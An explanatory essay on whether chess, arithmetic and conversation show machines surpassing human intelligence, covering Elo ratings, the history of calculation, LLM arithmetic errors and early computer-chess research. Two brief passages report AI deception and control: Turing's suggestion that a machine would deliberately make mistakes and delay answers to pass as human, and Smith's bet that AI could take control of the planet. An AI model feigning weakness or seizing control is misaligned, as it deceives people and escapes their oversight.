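# Chess, arithmetic and conversation as evidence that machines have surpassed human intelligence

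## What does it mean to say that machines have already surpassed human intelligence?

Electronic computers have calculated faster than any person since the 1940s. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the best chess programs have since become far stronger. More recently, programs that write text have passed for human in short typed conversations, which is roughly the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Some writers conclude from results like these that machines have already surpassed human intelligence, at least under certain definitions. Others reply that the results show little about intelligence, because a program can do one impressive thing and be useless at almost everything else.

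In this dispute, a narrow system is a program built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is a chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves. General intelligence means competence across many different kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones. Superhuman performance means doing a specified task better than the best human under stated conditions, such as a time limit.

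A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which its makers train to predict text and then adapt to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs fit poorly into the old division between narrow and general systems. The same model can write an essay, a computer program and a proof, so it is less narrow than a chess engine, but how general it is remains a large part of the debate.

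### The argument and its three readings

Stripped down, the case for "already surpassed" goes like this:

1. Some task defines intelligence, or at least indicates it.
2. A machine does that task better than the best human.
3. So the machine surpasses human intelligence, in that sense.

For arithmetic and chess, nobody seriously disputes step 2. The difficulty is in step 1, where "defines" and "indicates" lead to quite different arguments.

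If we define intelligence as doing the task well, the conclusion follows immediately, but it only restates step 2. Someone who defines intelligence as speed of calculation has to conclude that a pocket calculator is more intelligent than any mathematician. Most people would rather give up the definition than accept that.

If success at a task is only evidence of intelligence, the conclusion that machines have surpassed human intelligence can be false even when they outperform people at the task. Chess skill impresses us in a person because we suppose that it draws on memory, foresight and judgement, which the person can also use for other things. We would have to find out whether something similar is true of a machine, because winning at chess does not show it.

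Saying that machines "surpass" people could mean that they do better at one cognitive task, at most cognitive tasks, or at virtually all of them, and these claims need very different evidence.

One fair contest can show that a machine is better at one task. Showing that it is better at most tasks requires a list of tasks and a way of counting them, and there is no agreed list. Arithmetic could count as one task or four, and writing could count once while every board game counts separately. Someone could therefore push the machine's share above or below half by changing the list. The claim that machines are better at virtually all tasks also requires a list, but the details matter less because one broad area of failure would refute it. That claim is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom means by "superintelligence", though he also requires the machine to win by a wide margin.

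A machine that is better than humans at virtually all tasks is also better at most tasks, and at chess if chess is among them. But a machine can be better at chess without being better at most tasks, and better at most tasks without being better at virtually all. Much of the dispute comes from people treating these claims as interchangeable. One writer shows that machines are superhuman at some task but leaves the task out of the headline. A critic reads the headline as a claim about all tasks, points to something machines do badly, and concludes that the writer is wrong. Both can be right about what machines can and can't do.

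A second ambiguity is which humans the machine has to beat. CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. It is therefore better at this task than nearly everyone alive, since few people are radiologists. But its performance was not superhuman as defined above, because one of the four radiologists did better.

### Smith's case from calculation and memory

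In his 2026 essay *Superintelligence is already here, today*, which Asia Times reprinted, the economics writer Noah Smith makes the broad claim that machines have already surpassed human intelligence. He writes that a hundred years ago, the popular notion of intelligence would probably have included fast calculation and a good memory. After computers outdid people at both, people kept the word "intelligence" for whatever machines still could not do, such as logical reasoning and ordinary conversation. LLMs have now reached roughly human level at many of those things as well, and they still have a computer's advantages in speed and memory.

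He calls the combination superintelligent. An AI system can read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extract many of its basic conclusions. It can be an expert in every subject at once, while a person manages one or two, and it does not need to sleep.

Smith concedes that this intelligence is "jagged", meaning uneven, and that people remain better at some things. He replies that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and that his pet rabbit tells sounds apart better than he can, yet nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent.

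The comparison between humans and rabbits shows that one creature can be more intelligent than another overall without winning at every task, so pointing to a single failure does not refute Smith. But judging overall intelligence requires some way of weighing wins against losses. This is easy with humans and rabbits, because humans do better at almost any task one would think to list. People disagree about how to do the weighing when comparing humans with current AI.

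Smith also offers another standard, control of the planet. Humans took control from the other animals despite having worse short-term memory, so AI would not need to be better at everything to take it from humans. He bets that AI could do so today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of its own production chain. Those are demanding conditions. By this standard, AI had not surpassed humans when he wrote, and he is forecasting that it will.

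All three readings of "surpass" appear in the Asia Times text. Machines are superhuman at the single tasks of calculation and recall. On most tasks, Smith says that machines can do most of the kinds of cognitive work that only humans could do before, which is weaker than saying that they do it better. He thinks the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, is mostly about machines surpassing humans at everything, and he does not claim that this has happened.

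Smith thinks AI may never get much better than thoughtful people at judgement and taste. He says that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary man when discussing where to have lunch. Smith is therefore claiming that machines are superhuman at some tasks and about human at many others. This is a substantial claim, and plausible on the evidence he gives, but most readers will take "superintelligence" to mean a good deal more.

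His best evidence comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand conjectures, and in the months before the essay AI tools had helped to move about 100 of them into the "solved" column. Most of that help was a sort of literature search that turned up existing results. In at least two cases, though, an LLM produced an original and valid proof with little human input. Tao's description of the method suits Smith's thesis well: the machines sweep through a thousand problems and knock off the easiest, which no human mathematician would bother to do. Here the reasoning on each problem may be unremarkable while the scale is beyond any person. (The results did not stay at the easy end. Later in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.)

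Smith (2026) went further in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, writing that humans no longer are, or soon no longer will be, the most intelligent beings on the planet "in any meaningful functional sense of the word". That sounds like a claim about virtually all tasks. His evidence is that AI can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solve difficult open problems on its own and get top grades in graduate classes, and that most people can't do any of this. But outperforming most people doesn't show that AI outperforms the best people, and teenagers win gold medals at the Olympiad every year. Of these achievements, only solving the open problems might count as superhuman, and that depends on whether a human expert could have solved them with the same effort.

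Smith says only that humans have "arguably" lost their place already, and he grants that they still do some cognitive things better and that there is no single unarguable measure of intelligence. He then compares AI to a submarine, which moves faster than any fish without paddling fins. The comparison is a fair reply to people who insist that a machine must think in the human way before it counts. It is less useful for ranking machines against humans, because speed through water is one quantity that anyone can measure, and he has just said that intelligence is not.

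Forecasters sometimes make a similar leap from one kind of work to every kind. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common expectation that superintelligence across all domains will follow shortly after machines automate AI research. This expectation at least has a mechanism of a kind nobody proposes for chess, since each generation of models would be better at building the next. But Reed argues that automating research is not sufficient.

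### Stafford's case from chess

Tom Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* makes a much narrower claim than Smith's, though the two sound alike. Stafford describes chess as one domain in which superhuman intelligence has been the reality for decades. He is mainly interested in what happened to human players. More people play chess now than ever, even after Kasparov's defeat. Standards also rose, and faster among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn with a strong program at home. As evidence, he cites a 2020 study by Strittmatter and colleagues that measured human players by how often they chose the move that Stockfish, a leading engine, rates as best. Researchers who judge human play this way accept that the machine is better at this one task.

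Stafford doesn't extend the concession. He thinks AI neither values nor intends things. His title alone could easily suggest that he agrees with Smith, but he doesn't side with Smith on whether machines surpass people in general.

His numbers are Elo ratings. Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost to Deep Blue, Magnus Carlsen holds the human record at 2882, and the best engines are rated above 3600. A beginner might be rated 1000 and a strong club player 1800.

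The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out the formula that the American federation uses, which amounts to this:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and E is 1/2. If the opponent is 400 points stronger, E is 1/11, or about 0.09, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the player by ten. The number 400 was chosen for convenience. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the American federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, and using twice that number in the formula gives a player who is one class stronger an expected score of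 about 76%, close to three quarters. After each event, a player's rating rises if they scored more than the formula predicted and falls if they scored less.

A human rated 2837, about the level of the best living player, is 863 points below an engine rated 3700. Dividing 863 by 400 gives 2.16, and 10 to that power is about 144, so the human's E is 1/145, or roughly 0.007 points a game. If the human never won, that would mean one draw in about 72 games. On paper, the world's best player would do about as well against the engine as a good amateur, rated 1974, would do against the world's best player.

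The rating gap between engines and people is uncertain because engines get their ratings by playing engines and people get theirs by playing people. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would leave predictions for games between engines unchanged but sharply lower the human's expected score against them. Only games between engines and people can align the two scales, and there are few useful ones. In 2000 the Swedish group that rated chess computers lowered its whole list by 100 points because the top ratings looked too high beside human ratings. Lowering the engine's rating by 100 points in the example would raise the human's expected score from 0.007 to 0.012.

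Stockfish's developers also say that rating their program on a human scale is almost impossible. Some lists have rated it above 4000, but the developers warn against comparing ratings from groups with different reference points. A human would have to play Stockfish until they had at least a handful of draws and wins. At one draw in 72 games, five draws would take about 360 games.

The formula is also less reliable for gaps this large. The official table of the international federation, FIDE (2023), gives the weaker player an expected score of .00 for any gap above 735 points. This is partly rounding, but the table also uses a different curve, the normal distribution, which agrees with the formula above for small gaps and would give about 0.001 for this one.

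Results from actual games don't settle which number to believe. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Arthur Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between people and nearly 100,000 between engines. People facing a much stronger opponent scored somewhat better than predicted, while weaker engines scored worse than predicted. It is therefore unclear which correction to apply when a human plays an engine.

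The 0.007 figure is therefore an extrapolation, and the true figure could be several times larger or smaller. But the best engines are undoubtedly stronger than any human player. The 863-point gap between them measures only chess results.

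## Why did fast calculation stop counting as a sign of intelligence?

Machines beat people at arithmetic by a far wider margin than at chess, yet hardly anyone now offers arithmetic as proof that machines are intelligent. Admirers once told stories about the mental arithmetic that Leonhard Euler, Carl Friedrich Gauss and André-Marie Ampère did as children, and treated it as an early sign of mathematical genius. By about 1900, people with this skill were performing in vaudeville as "lightning calculators". The historian Lorraine Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* describes how calculation sank from an intellectual activity to a mechanical one between roughly 1800 and 1970.

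Calculation began losing prestige long before anyone had a machine that did it well, so the dates don't fit well with the obvious explanation that people stopped admiring calculation once machines could do it.

### De Prony's tables and Babbage's engine

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to calculate about 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read the economist Adam Smith on how pin-makers divide their work, and he decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned them into numerical instructions. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then did millions of additions and subtractions.

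The method of differences made this possible. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 more than the last. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. The worker never multiplies anything and doesn't need to know what a square is. Logarithms don't follow such an exact pattern, but over a short stretch a polynomial (a formula built from powers such as squares and cubes) comes very close to them, so workers can fill in the table by adding and subtracting.

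De Prony said that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with the most limited intelligence. This was one manager's opinion of people he looked down on, so it's weak evidence about anyone's intelligence. But it greatly impressed the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who concluded that a machine could replace these workers. He designed the Difference Engine to do the same repeated additions with gears. In 1832 he wrote that the workers' calculations could almost be called mechanical, although the workers had only quill pens.

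Babbage's engine never did the job he intended. The first calculating machine to sell successfully, Thomas de Colmar's Arithmometer, dates from 1820 but was not widely used until the 1870s. According to a 1933 survey of calculating machines, scientists still mostly worked in their heads, with pen, paper and printed tables.

### Was it the machines or the cheap workers?

De Prony and Babbage were calling calculation mechanical at least forty years before machines did much of it. This favours the view that calculation lost status because of the workers who did it, rather than because of machines. But it doesn't settle the matter, because for decades after de Prony, calculating for other employers could still be the start of a scientific career. Edwin Dunkin started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, as a "computer", which then meant a person who computes, and later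 became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. The astronomer Simon Newcomb also began as a computer.

The calculating prodigies lost their prestige later, as machines spread, and the case against them appeared prominently in books about calculating machines. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested two prodigies and found that they were remarkable for their memory and attention, at least for numbers. He also had one compete against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying by small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on longer problems.

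People probably first came to see calculation as mindless because low-paid workers did it, and machines then made that view widespread. Daston finds that the machines made people who calculated look more mechanical, but at first did little to make anyone think machines were intelligent.

Calculation was cheap labor rather than unskilled labor. In an interview with Jack Gross (2020), *Historicizing the Self-Evident*, Daston describes how astronomers at Oxford and Harvard recruited some of the first women graduates to calculate for half of what men earned. She adds that "mechanical" had been a disparaging word for manual work, and for the people who did it, since long before anyone applied it to calculation. Some of the contempt for calculation was therefore contempt for the people doing it. The work took intense concentration. Human computers in Britain rebelled in 1837 when their employers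 tried to add an hour to the day, and the French railways found that punch-card operators could manage only six and a half hours a day, for at most fourteen days in a row.

Calculating with machines still required thought. When Britain's Nautical Almanac, which published astronomical tables for navigators, brought in calculating machines around 1930, its superintendent had to redesign the work. One man had previously calculated a table of the Moon's movements in four or five months. Now six or seven people did it, following 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparing the work took 20 to 30 per cent of the total effort. The thinking was now done by whoever broke the problem into steps, which Daston sees as a rehearsal for computer programming.

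This history complicates Noah Smith's claim that people stopped counting fast calculation as intelligence after computers outdid them. Psychologists and mathematicians had separated calculation from mathematical talent by the early twentieth century, decades before the first electronic computers. Smith may still be right about popular opinion, which could have lagged behind the experts. But the experts' reasons were that workers with little mathematics could calculate reliably and that the best human calculators rarely excelled at anything else. Those reasons would hold even if nobody had ever built a calculating machine. Calculation is therefore an awkward example of the "AI effect", the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

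### Giant brains and a wrong sum

Electronic computers reopened the question of whether calculation is a sign of intelligence. ENIAC, which the US Army unveiled in 1946, could do about 5,000 additions a second. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley argued in *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* that a machine can think if it can calculate, draw conclusions and choose between courses of action.

Berkeley also had a stronger argument than speed. An adding machine needs an operator to decide what to do next. The new computers could follow a long list of instructions and pick the next one based on the result of the last, so they had taken over some of the human supervisor's work as well as the clerk's.

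*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper in which Turing proposed his conversation test, includes a sample exchange with an arithmetic error. The questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answerer pauses for about 30 seconds before giving 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and the wrong answer is exactly what someone would get by forgetting to carry a 1 from the tens column to the hundreds.

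Turing didn't comment on the mistake there, but later in the paper he considered the objection that a questioner could expose the machine by giving it arithmetic, because it would be too accurate. He replied that a machine built for this game would make mistakes deliberately. It would also have to delay its answers to long sums, since an instant reply would give it away.

Superhuman arithmetic doesn't help a machine pass Turing's test and can make it fail, because the machine has to seem human, which means calculating worse than it can. If calculation and conversation both count as evidence that machines have surpassed people, then in this test a display of the first can weaken the second.

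### Why language models get sums wrong

LLMs make mistakes in arithmetic without being told to. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google gave several leading models pairs of random numbers to add and told them to write just the answer. The numbers ran from one digit to 100, with 100 problems at each length. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Most models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, were already making a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

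An LLM can get a sum wrong even though the computers that run it do enormous numbers of multiplications to produce every word. Those multiplications work out which text should come next. The model can't direct them at the user's sum, much as a person can't use their own neurons as a calculator. It has to produce the digits of the answer the same way it produces any other text.

One difficulty for LLMs is that they write the leftmost digit of a sum first, before writing out any of the columns it may depend on. People learn to add from right to left because carries move left. For example, 123456 + 376543 is 499999, but 123456 + 376544 is 500000, so the model has to account for the last column to get even the first digit right.

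Bie and colleagues found that carries went wrong mostly in borderline cases, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it doesn't. About a fifth of columns are borderline in this way. If the model has a chance p of slipping at each of them, independently of the others, it gets through n of them with probability

(1 − p)^n

A 75-digit sum has about 15 borderline columns. If the model had a 2% chance of getting each one wrong, it would get all of them right about 74% of the time. This formula fits some of the models well, particularly Google's Gemma 3, and others only roughly.

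The other common error is misalignment, where the model in effect shifts one number sideways before adding. Part of the cause may be that LLMs take in text as tokens, or short chunks of characters. GPT-5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits, with any remainder at the end, and it did significantly better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. Chunking isn't the whole explanation, since models that process one digit at a time misaligned numbers more often overall. Together, borderline carries and misalignment accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

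Language models have more trouble with long multiplication. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit products, and the middle column adds ten of them plus whatever carries in. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) covers research which found that models match patterns instead of carrying out the procedure, and have particular trouble with the middle digits. Some models find the first digit of an answer more easily than the last. This would be strange for a person using the school method, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

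In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the rightmost digits wrong, they usually still got right whether it was odd or even. Wrong digits towards the left of the answer were more often off by one, as if the model had missed a carry. The models had apparently learned something true about the answer without a reliable method for finding it. A pocket calculator has the method built into its circuits, so it treats every carry the same way, for as many digits as it can hold.

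Giving the model a tool mostly solves the problem. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro write and run short programs, it avoided the steep decline that the other models showed. The remaining errors came when it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly. Newer models may add better without a tool, but bigger models in the study still made many mistakes, and the researchers doubt that size alone will fix them. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, since very few people could add two 20-digit numbers without paper.

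The claim that machines have surpassed human intelligence depends partly on what counts as the machine. Smith credits LLMs with the advantages computers have long had, including the one in arithmetic. An LLM that can run programs does have that advantage, but an LLM without them has much less of it.

### What the mathematics results add

De Prony's project separated calculation from mathematics. The workers at the bottom followed a procedure that the people above them had devised. LLMs have done surprisingly well at mathematics but remain unreliable at calculation.

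The International Mathematical Olympiad sets contestants under 20 six new problems each year, all requiring written proofs. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. That was a gold-medal score, though five human contestants got full marks.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced that their models had also got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. The companies reported these scores themselves, though Xiaohongshu says it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading and that no human helped. An investor also reported perfect scores for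 four other models. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents marked those papers, so those scores deserve less weight.

Full marks put a model level with the seven best contestants. They can't put it ahead, because 42 is the maximum.

FrontierMath is harder. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the benchmark's top tier, which has 43 problems. The model can run Python programs while it works, and it gets a point only if its final answer is correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its newest flagship model, reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4. That matches 40 correct answers out of 41, the number of Tier 4 problems that Epoch keeps private.

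This is also a company's figure for its own product, and OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. There is some evidence that this access didn't help an earlier model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The samples were small, and the result can't rule out an advantage for Astra. Epoch also corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so earlier and later scores aren't directly comparable.

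Despite these doubts, the mathematics results are much broader evidence than speed at sums. A calculator applies a procedure that somebody has already worked out, so its success at one sum is evidence only about its ability to do other sums. Olympiad and FrontierMath problems come from several branches of mathematics, and de Prony's workers could not have solved them by following a page of instructions, because the solver has to work out what to do.

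Both tests still consist of problems that people have already solved, a limit that open problems don't have. Mathematicians have known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240. OpenAI, which has published the proof, says that Astra helped to lower it to 186. The company had earlier released ten other results on open problems, but *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* quotes one of its researchers saying that they had also tried other major problems and failed. We therefore can't work out from the published successes how often the model succeeds. The commentary concludes that AI is now superhuman at advanced mathematics, as ordinary computers have long been at basic mathematics, and that superintelligence is a higher bar.

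This seems about right, if "superhuman" means that the model has solved some problems that the experts had not. But the model may still lack skills we would expect in a person who had solved them. Bie and colleagues observe that in people arithmetic is part of the foundation for advanced mathematics, so we can assume that someone who proves new theorems can also add. The models they tested still made carrying errors, although models of that generation were already winning olympiad medals.

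## Why was chess taken as a test of intelligence?

Calculation lost its prestige partly because a clerk who knew little mathematics could do it by following written steps. Nobody had such steps for playing chess well. When electronic computers arrived in the 1940s, people turned to chess almost at once to test whether a machine could do something that takes thought.

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, published the first article on how to program a computer to play chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gave four reasons for starting with this game: its rules and goal are exact, the problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, people generally believe that skilful play requires thinking, and a board of 64 squares with pieces that move in definite steps suits a digital computer.

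Nim is an example of a "trivial" game. Two players take turns removing matches from piles, and anyone who writes the pile sizes in binary and checks whether every column has an even number of ones can tell who is winning. Westinghouse exhibited a machine at the New York World's Fair that played Nim perfectly. Chess has no known rule like this. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that checked a million of these a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Choosing legal moves at random is the opposite extreme, and Shannon found that he could generally checkmate an opponent who did this in four or five moves.

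### What else chess had going for it

Other games have exact rules too, and researchers tried checkers, Nim and Go, though few people outside Asia played Go. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that researchers preferred chess because of the habits and institutions around it. Chess players had a standard notation, so researchers had a large stock of recorded games, openings and puzzles to test programs on. Tournaments had settled ways of deciding winners and disputes, and people who played by post were already used to opponents they couldn't see.

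Chess also had ratings, so a researcher could show how much stronger this year's program was than last year's. Researchers working on language or logical deduction had no comparable number.

Chess was also prestigious. Writers from Benjamin Franklin to Goethe had used it as a metaphor for war, politics and love. In 1770 the engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. It beat Franklin and Napoleon and drew crowds for 84 years. Edgar Allan Poe deduced that there was a man inside because the automaton sometimes lost, and he thought a real machine would always win. Shannon pointed out that Poe's conclusion was right but his reasoning was wrong, since it is much easier to build a machine that wins only occasionally.

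Ensmenger finds that people in computing took for granted that chess mastery meant general intelligence. By the 1960s, employers were using chess to pick programmers, and a 1965 article on hiring advised them to look for chess players. Many of those who chose chess as the test also played it, which may have influenced the choice. Turing and Shannon were both keen amateurs, and a US Open champion was among IBM's early programmers.

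Most of these advantages make chess easy to measure, but don't give any reason to think that chess measures intelligence. Researchers relied on the game's reputation for that.

### Shannon's dilemma

Shannon thought a good chess program would force us either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

The dilemma depends on the belief that chess requires thinking, which Shannon reported as the general opinion without arguing that it was true. If the belief is false, we can keep our existing concept of thinking and conclude that we were wrong about chess. It can be hard to tell whether someone has restricted the concept or corrected a mistake about the game, since in both cases they stop saying that chess takes thought.

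Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, suspected that people were mostly narrowing the concept of intelligence. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), he wrote that people in each period deny machines whichever mental abilities seem problematic at the time. They denied machines purpose in the 1940s and intelligence in the 1950s. In the 1960s, once programs could solve problems, some people said that machines could never really learn.

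But a critic who complained in the 1960s that chess programs couldn't learn was repeating an objection made before any of them existed. Shannon, their first designer, wrote in 1950 that the chief weakness of his proposed machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. He credited the machine with speed, accuracy and freedom from laziness, and the human mind with flexibility, imagination and the capacity to learn.

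### The 1958 claim and its hidden premise

Newell made a bolder claim in 1958 with Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had worked with him on an early chess program. They called chess the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

We can infer that a machine has general ability from its skill at chess only if playing chess well requires general ability. If it does, the makers of a machine that plays well must have found out how to produce general ability. If a machine can play well without it, the machine's success shows only that its makers found another way to produce good chess.

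In the 1950s there was a decent argument for treating chess as a test of intelligence. No machine can examine every continuation, so a good player has to pick out the few worth examining, and this seems to take judgement. Shannon cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. A machine that examined every possibility for three moves on each side would evaluate about a billion positions. Shannon worked out that this would take more than 16 minutes a move, even at a million positions a second, and that the machine would still play badly.

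Speed could achieve more than the argument implied. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it could have examined Shannon's billion in five seconds. It could play better than Kasparov without examining everything, because it searched deeply enough to make up for having much less judgement.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had partly protected themselves against this. According to Ensmenger, they insisted that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, and valued computer chess only as far as it tried to simulate human thought. But the famous sentence mentions only a successful machine, and most people who repeated the idea left out the condition about reasons.

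### The predictions and what happened

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reproduces the recollections of Hans Berliner, a strong player who later wrote chess programs. Berliner laughed when he heard the prediction. The program behind it had never played a tournament game, and he saw nothing in it that resembled master-level chess. Simon later told him that science needs such predictions because they push a field towards important goals. That may justify making a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right. George Baylor, a former student of Simon's, remarked that the prediction took 40 years to come true.

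In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the first prominent sceptics, mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers responded by arranging a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, a program written at MIT. Dreyfus lost, and a newsletter for AI researchers gleefully reported that he had been beaten by a machine that a ten-year-old could beat.

Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess, and Ensmenger reasonably calls his defeat irrelevant to his larger critique. But Dreyfus had brought up the ten-year-old in an attack on the whole field, so he too was using chess to judge how intelligent machines were. An argument based on machines playing chess badly weakens when they improve.

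In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence. Such a program, he wrote, might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

In February 1996 Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2. That one win convinced Hofstadter, who told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but you can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". Ensmenger presents this as a response to the 1997 match, but the article he cites appeared the year before, so Hofstadter changed his mind before any machine had won a match against a world champion. He chose the other option in Shannon's dilemma.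 His earlier belief is in print, so anyone can check that it was about what chess requires.

Before 1997, Kasparov said that no program would beat him or surpass human intelligence. His loss that year disproved only the first prediction. It would also have disproved the second if chess required general ability.

Computer experts were no better at predicting when a machine would win. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, wondered aloud in 1989 whether a program might beat the world champion in 1992. After the 1996 match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his introductory class that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next year. Within days, McDermott (1997) admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* and noted how many people were now rushing to say that Deep Blue was not intelligent.

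Simon and McCarthy's forecasts were too early and McDermott's was too late, which shows that progress was hard to forecast but not whether chess is a good test of intelligence. Hofstadter's error bears on that question because he had named a consequence of the hidden premise that anyone could check. It proved false when a machine that could only play chess beat the champion.

### Fruit flies

Chess research had a second justification, which applied even if a winning program was not intelligent. In the mid-1960s Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician at a physics institute in Moscow, reportedly called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credited him with the phrase only "to the best of my recollection". McCarthy thought Kronrod may have been defending himself against physicists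 who resented the computer time he was spending on a chess match by telegraph against Stanford.

Chess was cheap and quick to study, and researchers could hope that what they learned from it would apply elsewhere. McCarthy compared it to the fruit fly, which geneticists use to study heredity because a generation takes two weeks, thousands fit in a bottle and they are cheap to feed. Elephants are more useful animals, but nobody could have founded genetics on them. McCarthy used the comparison to answer people who told him to work on something practical.

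Psychologists had a similar hope. *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1988; first published in 1973) compared chess to the fruit fly, as a standard task on which psychology could build up knowledge. In their version, researchers study human players and use programs to model what the players are doing.

Using chess as a fruit fly calls for different research from using it as a test of intelligence. The aim is to learn about the mechanism rather than to build a machine that wins, so a program that loses may be more instructive than one that wins.

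### Racing flies

McCarthy thought that chess researchers had put winning ahead of science. In *AI as Sport*, published a month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) compared them to geneticists who had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for races: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

McCarthy pointed to specific methods that chess programmers had abandoned. Early programs picked out promising moves and ignored the rest, as people do, but from about 1969 the leading programs examined every move. An early Soviet program could take a move that had failed in one position and rule out similar moves in parallel positions. Programmers dropped that idea too, and McCarthy complained that their programs now rejected the same moves millions of times each. Human players also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side,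 and consider how the parts interact. McCarthy asked his readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected that people would play almost as well as before, but that programs would be unable to search deeply. He reported no games on such a board, so this was an educated guess.

An endgame McCarthy discussed in 1989 illustrates the complaint. White can win by walking the king around a group of pawns and capturing one of them. Black's king must stay within a set of eight squares to stop a white pawn from becoming a queen, but its exact moves within those squares make no difference. A person can see this plan without working through Black's moves one by one. If White's king started farther away, the win would take more moves but would be no harder to find. The programs at that year's world computer championship also solved the position, in three to twenty seconds, but they searched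 through individual moves, whereas McCarthy wanted a theory of the plan.

Ensmenger's history explains why hardly anyone worked on such theories. Shannon had preferred programs that examine only selected moves, but he described in detail only the simpler kind, which examines every move to a fixed depth. These simpler programs were easy to write and hard to break, and they played better on faster computers. After one of them won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the alternatives. From 1980 they could also compete for a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

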